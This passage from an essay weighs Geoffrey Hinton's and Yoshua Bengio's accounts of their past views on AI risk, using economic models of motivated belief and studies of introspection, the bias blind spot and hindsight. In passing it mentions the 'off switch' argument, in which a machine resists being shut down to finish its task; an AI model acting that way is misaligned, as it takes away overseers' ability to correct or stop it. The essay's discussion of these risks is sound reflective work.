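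The 2015 exchange also complicates the contrast between Hinton, who pleads ignorance, and Bengio, who says a motive influenced his beliefs. Hinton also named a motive when he said he enjoyed discovery too much to stop, but he was explaining what he did, not what he believed. Bengio describes motivated reasoning, like that of a smoker who persuades himself that cigarettes will not hurt him. On misuse, Hinton in 2015 sounded as if he knew the risk and continued because he enjoyed the work.

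If so, his position was closer to guilty regret than he now allows. It was still not the same, because a scientist can foresee that other people will misuse his discovery without knowing that it is wrong to make it. Whether Hinton was wrong to continue depends on how much good he expected from AI and whether his stopping would have prevented any of the harm. He has often said that it would not have.

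### Whether somebody else would have done it

Hinton called this "the normal excuse" in 2023, and philosophers discuss it under the name of replaceability. In 2025 he gave it a number. Sun quotes him as saying that without Newton or Einstein things would have been delayed a lot, but that without him they might have been delayed "a week or two". Set out in full, the argument seems to run as follows:

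1. If Hinton had not worked on neural networks, other people would have developed much the same AI.
2. They would have done so only a week or two later.
3. A delay of a week or two would have made no real difference to the harm that AI does.
4. A person is guilty of contributing to a harm only so far as his contribution made a difference to it.
5. So Hinton has little or nothing to feel guilty about.

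There is good reason to accept the claim that others would have developed the same AI. Hinton was one of many people who built the field. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he called the Nobel Prize a recognition of a large community and credited his mentors, his students, Bengio and LeCun. Khatchadourian reports that deep learning took off after 2010 because data and cheap video-game processors became plentiful, without any profound theoretical breakthrough. Once both were available, somebody would surely have tried combining them.

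A week or two is much harder to believe, and the best evidence against it comes from Hinton. At the same press conference, he recalled that most people in AI had said neural networks would never work. He told the Nobel interviewer that the field had basically refused to let people publish work on them in its journals. When almost everyone thinks an idea is worthless, the few who keep working on it are hard to replace. Hinton credits his students with making things work, but he had recruited them and convinced them that neural networks weren't a lost cause, so the people who would have done the work in his place included some he had persuaded to take it up.

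Hinton likes to compare neural networks to continental drift, the theory that the continents move. He dates the theory to around 1920 and remembers hearing a radio programme about it when he was about nine, in the late 1950s, when nearly all geologists still thought it was rubbish. In his comparison, a correct theory with plenty of evidence went unaccepted for more than thirty years. This suggests that, without Hinton, a delay of years in AI is more plausible than one of days, though not necessarily a delay of thirty years, since faster computers would have kept making neural networks look better. Nobody can calculate the figure, and Hinton may have given his only out of modesty.

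The size of the delay matters because Hinton now fears that people won't have enough time to learn how to coexist with superintelligence. If AI smarter than people is between 4 and 19 years away, another two years would add between a tenth and a half to the time remaining. By his own standards, that would be worth having. So the argument, which works if his absence would have delayed AI by a fortnight, is much weaker if the delay would have been two years.

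The principle that people are to blame only for what wouldn't have happened without them is also doubtful. A locksmith who copies a key for a burglar can't clear himself by proving that the shop next door would have copied it. If he could, so could the shop next door, and nobody would be to blame for the key. Likewise, nobody would be to blame for AI if each of several hundred researchers could excuse himself by saying that the others would have managed without him. A single researcher who refuses may still achieve very little, which matters when he is deciding what to do with his life, but it doesn't follow that he bears no responsibility for what he helps to make.

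Hinton applies similar reasoning to countries. In 2023 he declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, which Bengio signed, because "China's not going to stop developing it for six months". He also thought that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. It is consistent to want a pause and doubt that a petition will produce one. But when everyone who could stop expects the others to continue, nobody stops, and the expectation proves correct. Hinton recognises this. He told Rothman that if the United Nations really worked, it could possibly stop AI, though he doubted that even this would be enough.

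Even if all the premises are true, the argument excuses only the research. It compares Hinton working on neural networks with Hinton not working on them, but he had other options. He could have made the same discoveries and told his keynote audience in 2015 what he told Bostrom afterwards. He could have encouraged some of his students to work on control, as he now urges the best young researchers to do. Perhaps nobody would have listened, but very few people in 2015 could have given that warning with the authority of a founder of deep learning, so he can't say that somebody else would have given it in his place. In Stockholm he said he regretted not thinking about safety earlier, and to his credit he has never offered the normal excuse for that.

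### Whether the excuse is itself a comforting belief

Hinton's words suggest that his belief that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't is motivated reasoning. He told a newspaper in 2023 that he consoled himself with it, and he called it an excuse. But a comforting belief can still be true, and Hinton had noticed that he was consoling himself, which motivated reasoners usually don't.

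Better evidence on his side is that his claim to have made little difference reduces his share of the credit as well as the blame. Someone only looking for comfort would more likely disclaim only the blame. He made the claim most strongly a year after winning the Nobel Prize. He told Zhao that the media love a story in which one person did something, and that in science this is nearly always nonsense.

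However, Hinton advises young researchers not to abandon an idea that everyone else rejects until they have worked out why it is wrong, and he presents his own career as an example of how such stubbornness can pay off. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he told the Nobel interviewer. A researcher can be stubborn and right and still be replaceable. But Hinton seems to give his persistence much of the credit when he explains how neural networks survived, and to treat it as having made only about two weeks' difference when he explains why he does not feel guilty.

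His way of putting the excuse has also changed. In 2015 he mentioned "the usual arguments" for doing the research without saying what they were, but said the truth was that he found discovery too sweet. In 2023 he offered what he called the normal excuse. By 2025 he no longer called it an excuse, and gave the week or two simply as a reason for not feeling guilty. Over much the same years, Bengio's account of himself became harsher. Hinton may simply have thought the question through and decided that the excuse was sound. But he has offered no new evidence for it, and his own history of the field counts most strongly against the estimate that comforts him most.

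## Whether the earlier dismissal was bias or honest error

Hinton may have judged himself too leniently, and Bengio too harshly. Someone who was badly wrong about something important can easily decide that he must have been biased, even if he made an honest error, one that a careful, unbiased person could have made with the evidence available at the time. The many interviews Bengio gave between 2016 and 2019, before he had anything to confess, are a better guide to what he thought then than his later memories.

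### The case for honest error

University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) reports that in 2012 Bengio considered a mouse's brain far superior to any algorithm, but invited people to ask him again in ten years. ChatGPT came out in 2022, at the end of those ten years.

Bengio's low opinion of the machines was reasonable for most of that decade. Asked about the fear of an AI takeover in Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he said he used to think the field deserved the name "artificial stupidity". To teach a car to drive itself, people had to label huge numbers of images by hand, marking the pedestrians and the road. No animal learns like that, and he concluded that researchers were missing something big. In Voices in AI's *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017), the host said he had never found a chatbot that could tell him whether a nickel or the sun is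 bigger. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to give computers common sense. Even a scientist with no motive to dismiss the risk could have watched machines fail at such questions every day and doubted that they would soon escape human control.

His forecast was also ordinary. Lovely cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the largest on the subject, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Few of these researchers had a reputation like Bengio's to protect, but the typical one in 2022 expected something close to what he did, and moved a long way in the same year that he did.

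Bengio changed his mind when the evidence changed. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says ChatGPT made him realise things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He gave up his view within months, even though doing so hurt him somewhat and he had already found failures in ChatGPT that he could have used as an excuse to keep it.

On this account, his only mistake was misjudging the speed of progress, as nearly everyone did. That mistake already explains his dismissal of the risk, so blaming wishful thinking as well adds a cause that nobody can observe. Honest error is the better explanation unless the record contains something that a wrong forecast can't explain.

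### How a wish could steer a scientist's belief

Kunda's experiments suggest that wishes can mislead ordinary people, though it may seem unlikely that they would mislead someone who weighs evidence for a living. Economists have instead asked what a person stands to gain from a false belief.

George Akerlof and William Dickens published the best-known model in 1982, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that people have some control over their beliefs because they can choose which information to dwell on, and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. In the model, workers take a dangerous job before any protective equipment exists. They know the true risk of an accident, and the fear makes them unhappy. A worker can escape the fear by coming to believe that the job is safe, but then he will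 not buy a protective device that later goes on sale, even though it is well worth its price. If the fear is bad enough, escaping it outweighs the added risk of an accident later, so he is better off believing that the job is safe even though he started with accurate information.

The people in this model deceive themselves even though they are not stupid and have enough evidence, so ability does not protect them from doing so. The worker has one good reason not to deceive himself too far, since he may lose a hand himself. A researcher who dismisses a danger from his own field has much less reason to be careful, because most of the harm would fall on other people and may come late.

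Suppose the danger is real, and one researcher would spare the world 1,000 units of expected harm by taking it seriously and changing his work. His own share of that harm is 10 units, but he feels it as only 5 because it is decades away. If he faced the danger, he would lose 20 units of pleasure and pride in his work and suffer 10 units of fear. Dismissing it spares him those 30 units but leaves him with the 5, so he comes out 25 units ahead while the world loses 1,000.

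Now suppose a new AI system convinces him that the danger is close. He feels his share of the harm at its full size of 10 units, but dismissing the danger still leaves him 20 units better off than facing it. News about timing barely changes the result for someone who bears so little of the harm. But suppose he also begins to think of his children whenever he dismisses the danger, and this causes him 40 units of distress. Dismissing it now leaves him 20 units worse off.

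| The researcher's situation | Comfort he keeps by dismissing the danger | His own share of the harm | Distress at looking away | Result of dismissing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger seems distant | 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 better off |
| The danger seems close | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 better off |
| The danger seems close and he thinks of his children | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 worse off |

The figures are invented, and nobody consciously makes this calculation. Once the danger seems close, any distress above 20 units reverses the result. This fits what Bengio told 80,000 Hours, that he needed a second emotion, love of his children, to overcome the wish to feel good about his work. But the fit is weak evidence, because anyone who had heard his story could choose numbers to match it.

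Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, applied similar reasoning to groups in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, people work on a shared project and receive a warning that it may be a bad one. Each person can face the warning, or ignore it and keep looking forward to success. Whether one member's denial encourages the others depends on whether it hurts them. If colleagues who ignore the warning make everyone's prospects worse, and nobody can escape the consequences, the truth becomes more painful to face, so each person has more reason to ignore the warning too. The same group might have faced the facts if enough members had done so at the start.

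AI research could well be a group of this kind. A researcher who decides that AI may kill everyone can't escape the danger by changing jobs, because his colleagues will carry on without him. Suppose this raises his fear in the example from 10 units to 20. Dismissing the danger then preserves 40 units of comfort, and he is better off facing it only if the distress exceeds 30 units, instead of 20. Bénabou's model also weakens the argument that Bengio's forecast must have been honest because most researchers shared it, since shared denial would produce the same agreement.

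Both models show that a wish could steer a capable person's belief, but they are far from showing that one steered Bengio's. They also leave out Kunda's point that people need respectable reasons for believing what they like. A worker who sees someone lose a hand every week can't believe the job is safe, even if believing it would make him calmer. Before 2022 Bengio had plenty of respectable reasons. His case is difficult because the weakness of AI systems at the time would have reassured an unbiased person and also given a biased one an excuse.

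### What he did and told interviewers before 2023

The two explanations predict different behaviour. If wishful thinking biased Bengio, he would probably have asked for stronger evidence of loss of control than of dangers that didn't threaten his research. He would have stopped thinking about loss of control because it seemed far off, without asking what should be done in the meantime, and he would have changed his mind later than the evidence warranted. If he only misjudged the speed of progress, he would probably have judged all dangers by the same standard and changed his mind promptly.

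The public record is in some ways more favourable to Bengio than his own admissions. In 2016 he told Knight that AI was not about to improve itself out of human control, because machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to consider the eventual consequences, Bengio said, "Absolutely." He was more worried about misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a discussion of the interview on the forum LessWrong, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had spoken with Bengio about the issue several times and that his professor's views had shifted.

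By January 2017 Bengio had signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference on beneficial AI, and an open letter against autonomous weapons. When Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, suggested that he had not thought about AI safety quite as much before the conference, he agreed. He had found a talk by Stuart Russell inspiring. One principle is that designers should be able to assure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Bengio accepted it but thought "assured" was too strong, since it might not be possible to align a machine completely.

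In 2023 he told Lovely that if asked ten or even five years earlier whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that people would just build it to do what they wanted. But he had publicly expressed doubt about this in 2017, so he may have remembered himself as more naive than he was.

In July 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio and his co-investigators at the university received $1.6 million of this, or $400,000 a year, which was all he had said he could use productively. He had proposed several research directions, and the foundation's staff found that his view of AI safety overlapped significantly with their own. The Future of Life Institute had recommended this kind of research in the 2015 open letter that set off his argument with David Krueger.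 One commenter in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, another forum discussion, remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years before, and thought the conference had changed his mind.

Bengio left this grant out of his 2023 essay, although it is the best evidence that he wasn't simply refusing to consider the risk. It doesn't entirely rule out bias. He had told Conn that he would be "much more comfortable with my own technical work" if he knew he was acting responsibly. He was explaining why scientists should speak to politicians and the press, but a side project on safety could bring the same comfort without changing his main research.

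After 2017 Bengio seems to have become less worried again. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford asked him about the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Bengio said that he was not concerned, that such scenarios were not compatible with how people built AI, and that they were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He still thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but feared it distracted from more pressing ones. Nothing had happened since the conference to make the danger smaller. Perhaps he sounded more worried among people who worked on safety and more reassuring when a journalist mentioned Musk. That is common and need not be dishonest, but it means that no single interview from these years settles what he believed.

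Bengio's "ridiculous" remark was about the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine with human emotions turns on its creator, though critics have treated it as his verdict on AI risk in general. It appeared in a New York Times profile by Bilefsky (2019), *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About “Killer Robots”*, which Gulf News reprinted. Bengio said that people imagine this scenario because they project their own psychology into machines, which have no egos and are not slaves longing for freedom. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours quoted him as having said "delusional and fantastical", Bengio denied using those words. Wiblin corrected the quotation to "ridiculous" and suggested that it might have been about the Terminator scenario in particular. Bengio thought so too, and said that the scenario, including its time travel, was indeed ridiculous.

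So the remark is less damning than it sounds. It answers the film well, but it doesn't address the argument about off switches that Krueger had sent him years earlier, in which the machine needs only a task to finish, not an ego. A motivated reasoner would choose to refute the silliest version of an unwelcome argument, but anyone whom a reporter had asked about *The Terminator* would also respond to that version.

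Six months later Bengio did discuss the serious version in public. In September 2019 Russell argued at length on Facebook with LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had published an article against fears of an AI takeover. Bengio joined in, mostly as a mediator. He wrote that it was not clear that people could solve the problem of giving machines the right objectives, that he liked Russell's approach to it, and that it was not too early to start thinking about such things. He had now accepted most of Russell's argument, and was reassured only by his belief that machines able to defeat human safeguards were probably not coming in the near future.

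### Jobs, weapons and loss of control

Bengio's interview with Ford is the best place to look for a double standard, because he discussed several dangers in one sitting. He said AI would take jobs, and that the only uncertainty was whether this would take one decade or three. He thought it really important to start thinking about the problem right now. If people in the nineteenth century had foreseen the course of the Industrial Revolution, he said, they might have avoided much of the misery. On loss of control, he said that things might be different in a few decades and that he had no idea. He treated a few decades of uncertainty as a reason to hurry on job losses, but as a reason to leave loss of control to others.

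He had an honest reason for treating economic disruption and loss of control differently. He told Ford that if all basic research on AI stopped tomorrow, engineers could still transform the economy with what they already knew, whereas loss of control depended on discoveries nobody had made. An unbiased person would also worry more about the danger that needed no new breakthroughs.

That reason justifies giving loss of control less attention, but Bengio went further and argued that the debate shouldn't focus on it. He was willing to act early against another danger, campaigning against killer robots partly to stop people from building them. Loss of control was the one large danger he exempted from this precautionary reasoning, and it was also the one that cast doubt on his own research. This is some evidence of wishful thinking, but it is weak, because a person who thought loss of control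 very improbable would have behaved in the same way.

In the 2023 essay, Bengio writes that he had never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. But in 2019, after noting that people use algebra to aim missiles, he told the New York Times, "You can't blame the inventor of algebra for war." He had evidently considered whether a scientist is responsible for how others use his discoveries, and had found a comfortable answer. Algebra is a poor comparison for the human-level intelligence he was trying to build, because algebra can't pursue goals of its own.

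### Ten years or a hundred

In an October 2017 interview on Voices in AI, Bengio said he was certain that machines would one day match people, but he declined to say when. He compared the researcher to a climber who can't see what lies behind the mountain in front of him. Existing tools, with some incremental work and enough computing power, might get there "in maybe ten years", or an unforeseen obstacle might hold everyone up for a hundred. He also expected progress to speed up for a while because the number of researchers was growing exponentially.

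This was an excellent forecast. Five years later, more computing power and existing methods produced much of what he had thought might need a new idea. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the claim that he dismissed the risk because he thought it was decades to centuries away. In 2017, at least, he thought it might be ten years away and that nobody could tell.

Someone who believes this can't leave the problem to a later generation. Suppose Bengio had put the chance of the ten-year case at 10%, and the chance of disaster in that case at 10%. Together those give a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in little more than a decade. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going really badly was unacceptable to him. He could have worked out such a figure in 2017, without waiting for ChatGPT. He might instead have put the chance of the ten-year case at 0.1%, which would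 have made the risk much lower. But he treated the uncertainty as a reason to give no number at all, and he seems not to have asked what he ought to do about it.

Bengio may have stopped there because of wishful thinking, but a scientist's ordinary habits would also explain it. In the essay, he recalls that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take every precaution. Scientists learn to be cautious in Fermi's way, by not claiming more than they can support, and this becomes a mistake only when they have to decide what to do. Bengio may have made that mistake about AI without wanting anything in particular to be true. It would still have been an error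 of reasoning, because the case for precaution didn't depend on anything that happened in 2022. He could already have argued before then, as he now does in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that even a small probability matters when the harm could be so large.

Russell shared Bengio's doubts about the technology. He told Ford that deep learning was only a small part of what AI would need, and that the idea of using it alone to build a factory was "a complete pipe dream". If anything, he expected less of deep learning than Bengio did. Yet he was directing a research centre devoted to keeping AI compatible with human interests, so thinking advanced AI was far off can't by itself explain why Bengio was calm about the danger. Russell had not built his career on deep learning and had little to lose by criticising it. But the two men may also have differed in temperament, and one comparison can't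 show which difference mattered.

### Whether he changed his mind late

Bengio changed his mind quickly in early 2023, which is good evidence that he could follow the facts when he had to. But those facts had been building up for some time. He told Ford in 2018 that the breakthroughs in speech recognition around 2010, computer vision in 2012, machine translation in 2014 and 2015, and the game of Go in 2016 "were really not expected". In 2014 his own group's image-captioning program had amazed him, and he said that a year earlier he would not have thought it possible so soon.

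A forecaster who keeps seeing breakthroughs arrive earlier than expected should start to expect them sooner. Holding Bengio to this standard is a little unfair, since people remember breakthroughs better than failed projects, and he also knew of problems, such as common sense, on which progress had been slow. Still, he described these surprises in the same conversation in which he called loss of control science fiction, and he doesn't seem to have connected the two.

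In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. It wrote fluent text, and it was little more than a larger version of earlier models. The PhD student who had reported Bengio's movement in 2016 returned to the same discussion about six years later and wrote that GPT-3 had helped to change people's views somewhat. Bengio does not report that GPT-3 changed his. In his essay, he describes AI's mastery of language as "completely unexpected" and writes that it struck him in the months after ChatGPT's release.

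Perhaps he was two years late, but this too has an innocent explanation. He had based his forecast on deliberate reasoning, which GPT-3 did badly, so it was reasonable to wait and see whether larger models would improve at it. Most of his colleagues waited as well. In the 2022 survey, two years after GPT-3, the median date was still 2060. Either they all made the same honest mistake or, as in Bénabou's model, they helped one another ignore the evidence. The surveys can't show which, because everyone who answered them worked in the field.

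### How much each explanation accounts for

Bengio's belief that human-level AI was probably a long way off is separate from his conclusion that he didn't need to change what he was doing.

The long forecast looks like honest error, or very nearly. Most experts shared it, it fit what machines could do at the time, and Bengio held it with more humility in 2017 than he now remembers. Without any preference about the answer, he would probably have believed much the same thing until 2020 and perhaps until the end of 2022, though he might have noticed the run of surprises a little sooner.

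Honest error explains his inaction much less well. By 2019 he had accepted that nobody knew how to give powerful machines the right objectives, and two years earlier he had said that human-level AI might be only ten years away. He often argued for precautions against other uncertain dangers. An unbiased person in his position might have kept the same forecast and still asked what a short timeline would require of him. He would probably have made safety a central part of his laboratory's work, and would not have told the public that the subject was a distraction. A scientist's dislike of speculation explains part of this failure. But it didn't stop him from speculating about jobs, so his wish to feel good about his work probably explains a good part of the rest.

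Bengio's wish can't have been very strong, since it kept him from following up an argument that he had no immediate need to follow up, and it gave way within months once he had a machine he could test. In October 2026, he wrote that he had fallen into the trap of motivated reasoning. That probably explains why he was so content not to examine his belief that human-level AI was far off, but he was too hard on himself if he meant that it was why he held the belief.

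## How well people can report their own past bias

Bengio knows things about his past that no interviewer could find out, such as whether Stuart Russell's book made him uneasy when he read it in 2019. But he could still be wrong about whether a wish distorted his judgment. People who sincerely explain why they once thought or did something are often wrong, and psychologists have shown this in experiments where they controlled the real cause.

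### Guessing at one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which researchers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

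In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions that the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

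Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, and this feels like remembering. They are right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one. For example, a man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him can correctly give that reason without any special insight into his own mind.

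Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor, in versions that differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. The researchers compared ratings across the versions to measure each detail's real effect. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For how much they liked her, how sympathetic she seemed and how flexible, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect them, and were about as accurate as the women on intelligence and about as inaccurate on the other ratings.

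Bengio's explanation could be a guess of this kind. He told 80,000 Hours that the drive to look the other way was unconscious. If so, he couldn't have observed it and must have inferred it from what he did and what he believes about people in general. The inference may well be correct, since wanting to think well of oneself does influence belief. But most people would find this explanation plausible, so he might have arrived at it even if something else had kept him from worrying.

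Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves less accurately over time, because people forget what influenced them and fall back on stock explanations. Bengio published his account four years after he read Russell's book, and his wording has since become more like a textbook's.

They also expected people to look for causes as large as the effects. The insomniacs in one study blamed stress, or even neurosis, and overlooked causes such as an overheated bedroom. Bengio now believes that he ignored a possible threat to everyone alive. A weakness in human nature seems a more fitting explanation for that than a scientist's habit of not putting numbers on speculative forecasts, but the habit could have been enough.

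Critics have found many problems with this research. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier studies selectively, and that their results may reflect what the experiments led people to say. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to observe. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed. They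 describe it as perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they knew of no experimental programme that continued it.

The evidence therefore suggests that people often can't tell which of several influences moved them, though they sometimes know their own reasons. This casts doubt on Bengio's diagnosis, because his wish to feel good about his work, his colleagues' agreement, his scientific caution and the weakness of AI systems at the time would each have left him unworried. He can't find out what he would have thought in 2019 if one of them had been absent.

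Nisbett and Wilson do accept that people know many private facts better than any observer does, including what they were paying attention to and what they felt. When Bengio told Garrison Lovely that he hadn't really wanted to look in uncomfortable places, he was reporting a feeling, and he is the best witness to it, though he was recalling it years later. He has much less authority when he says that the feeling is why he minimised other people's arguments, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

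### Seeing bias in other people

People are usually reluctant to admit bias. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. A later class of 30 gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the people around them.

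In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 said that a fair measure would rate them lower. Most said they had been accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

The researchers also gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and assigned one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. Students in these pairs believed that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test more than their own score had influenced theirs. Nearly all of this difference came from the high scorers, who readily saw bias in the low scorers' complaints.

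This result has held up better than most in social psychology. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They found a large gap, about one standard deviation, between how biased people rated themselves and how biased they rated others. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the gap again among 1,057 people and 18 biases, but they doubt that it is purely a failure of self-knowledge. In the surveys, participants first read that a bias is common, then rate how far the average person shows it. Some may rate others as more biased just because they are repeating what they read, since the description doesn't say that they are biased themselves.

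If most people won't admit a bias even after reading a description of it, Bengio's admission is unusual and deserves some credit. But he was describing his 2019 self, and by 2023 he saw AI very differently. Pronin and colleagues argue that people assume they see the world as it is, and so infer that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Bengio may have found bias in his earlier self as easily as people find it in their opponents, and with as much risk of being unfair.

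Pronin and colleagues found no blind spot for failings that become obvious afterwards. The Stanford students attributed procrastination, and underestimating how long their work would take, to themselves at least as readily as to their classmates. A missed deadline is hard to overlook, and so was the error in Bengio's forecast once ChatGPT appeared. But a missed deadline shows only that the estimate was wrong, not whether the person who made it was thinking wishfully or had good reasons and bad luck. Admitting the mistake also doesn't prevent the next one, as Pronin and colleagues say they know from their own manuscripts.

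Bengio also wrote in 2023 that biases were "most likely still involved" in his thinking, as in everyone's. This is to his credit, but such a general admission is easier to make than it seems. The Stanford students also conceded a fair amount of bias in general, since 5 on their scale meant "somewhat". They resisted admitting that bias had affected a particular judgment they had just made. Bengio has made that harder kind of admission about his view in 2019, but only the general kind about his present view. His essay doesn't name any current belief that he suspects bias has shaped.

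### Looking down on an earlier self

People often fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student whom they had given persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked these students to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing all along.

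Bengio hasn't forgotten that he changed his mind, and interviews and headlines would remind him if he did. If anything, he overstates the change, remembering himself as more naive about AI safety than his 2017 statements show he was.

The psychologists Anne Wilson and Michael Ross propose a theory that would explain this, which is that people keep a good opinion of themselves partly by criticising their past selves. In *From chump to champ* (2001), they report six studies in which people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones. People criticised their earlier selves even when comparison with ratings made at the time showed no improvement, and they saw more improvement in themselves than in their acquaintances or siblings over the same period.

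One of their methods was to change how long ago the past seemed. In *Change Over Time*, Lawson describes how they asked students to rate themselves on twelve traits, as they were now and as they had been two months earlier, at the start of term. Some students read instructions that made the start of term sound recent, and others read instructions to think "all the way back" to it. Only the students for whom it felt distant rated their earlier selves as worse than their current ones. In her thesis, *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?*, Wilson also found that students who remembered being socially unsuccessful thought better of their current social success when she made that past feel remote.

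This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the blind spot. Lawson tried to repeat the finding with 80 students in 2005 and found no general tendency for people to disparage their past selves, although a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. FORRT's *It feels like yesterday*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a mixed result for a related study of how distant people feel from their good and bad experiences. The replication, which had more than 3,000 participants, found that people felt slightly closer to a past success, but it did not find the expected link with self-esteem.

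The most serious challenge is to the idea that people criticize their past selves in order to flatter themselves. In *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) ran six experiments with 1,796 people and confirmed that people judge the distinctive features of their past selves harshly, but found no evidence of this motive. Their explanation is that good qualities are common and much alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. People who think about what they have in common with their earlier selves will therefore tend to think of good qualities, while people who think about how they have changed will tend to think of faults they used to have.

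This fits Bengio's essay and doesn't imply that he is vain. He set out to explain how he had changed, so he had reason to recall his complacency. He left out the grant for safety research that he accepted in 2017, which doesn't help to explain the change because it is something his earlier and present selves have in common.

The belief that one was biased in the past and now sees clearly is attractive because it turns an old failure into a sign of present insight. It also supports a person's current opinions better than an honest error would. If Bengio misjudged the speed of progress because forecasting AI is very hard, his new estimate of 5 to 20 years may be as wrong as the old one. If he misjudged it because of wishful thinking that he has since overcome, he has more reason to trust his current views.

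There are also reasons to trust Bengio's account of his own bias. In 2023 he could have given a much more comfortable explanation, that nearly everyone had been surprised. This was true, and Hinton has said something close to it without much damage to his reputation. Instead Bengio described a failing that a scientist would be ashamed of. He also began to criticise himself within months of changing his mind, whereas Wilson and Ross expect people to be kind to their recent selves. The timing is only a partial defence, because the recent past can feel remote to someone who has been through an upheaval. *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self* reports that the feeling of distance depends only modestly on how much time has passed.

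### Hindsight

Even people who don't want to flatter themselves find it hard to judge their earlier ignorance fairly. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than people who hadn't heard it did, even when it was false.

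Hindsight can make an ordinary mistake seem to need a special explanation. Suppose that in 2019 a careful forecaster would have given AI a 10% chance of mastering language by 2023, and that Bengio would have said 5%, which is a little too low. Once AI has mastered language, the result seems to have been predictable, and he may feel that any careful person would have said 50%. He then wonders how one of the best-informed people in the world could have underestimated the chance tenfold, when his estimate was really half of what it should have been and hindsight added the rest of the apparent error.

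Bengio has avoided the simplest form of this bias, since he admits that AI's mastery of language surprised him. He may be more prone to it when he looks back on the warnings. David Krueger's emails and Russell's book stand out to him now because he has come to agree with them. In 2019 their warnings were among many claims about the future of AI, including confident predictions that deep learning was about to stall, and he did not know which ones he would later wish he had taken seriously.

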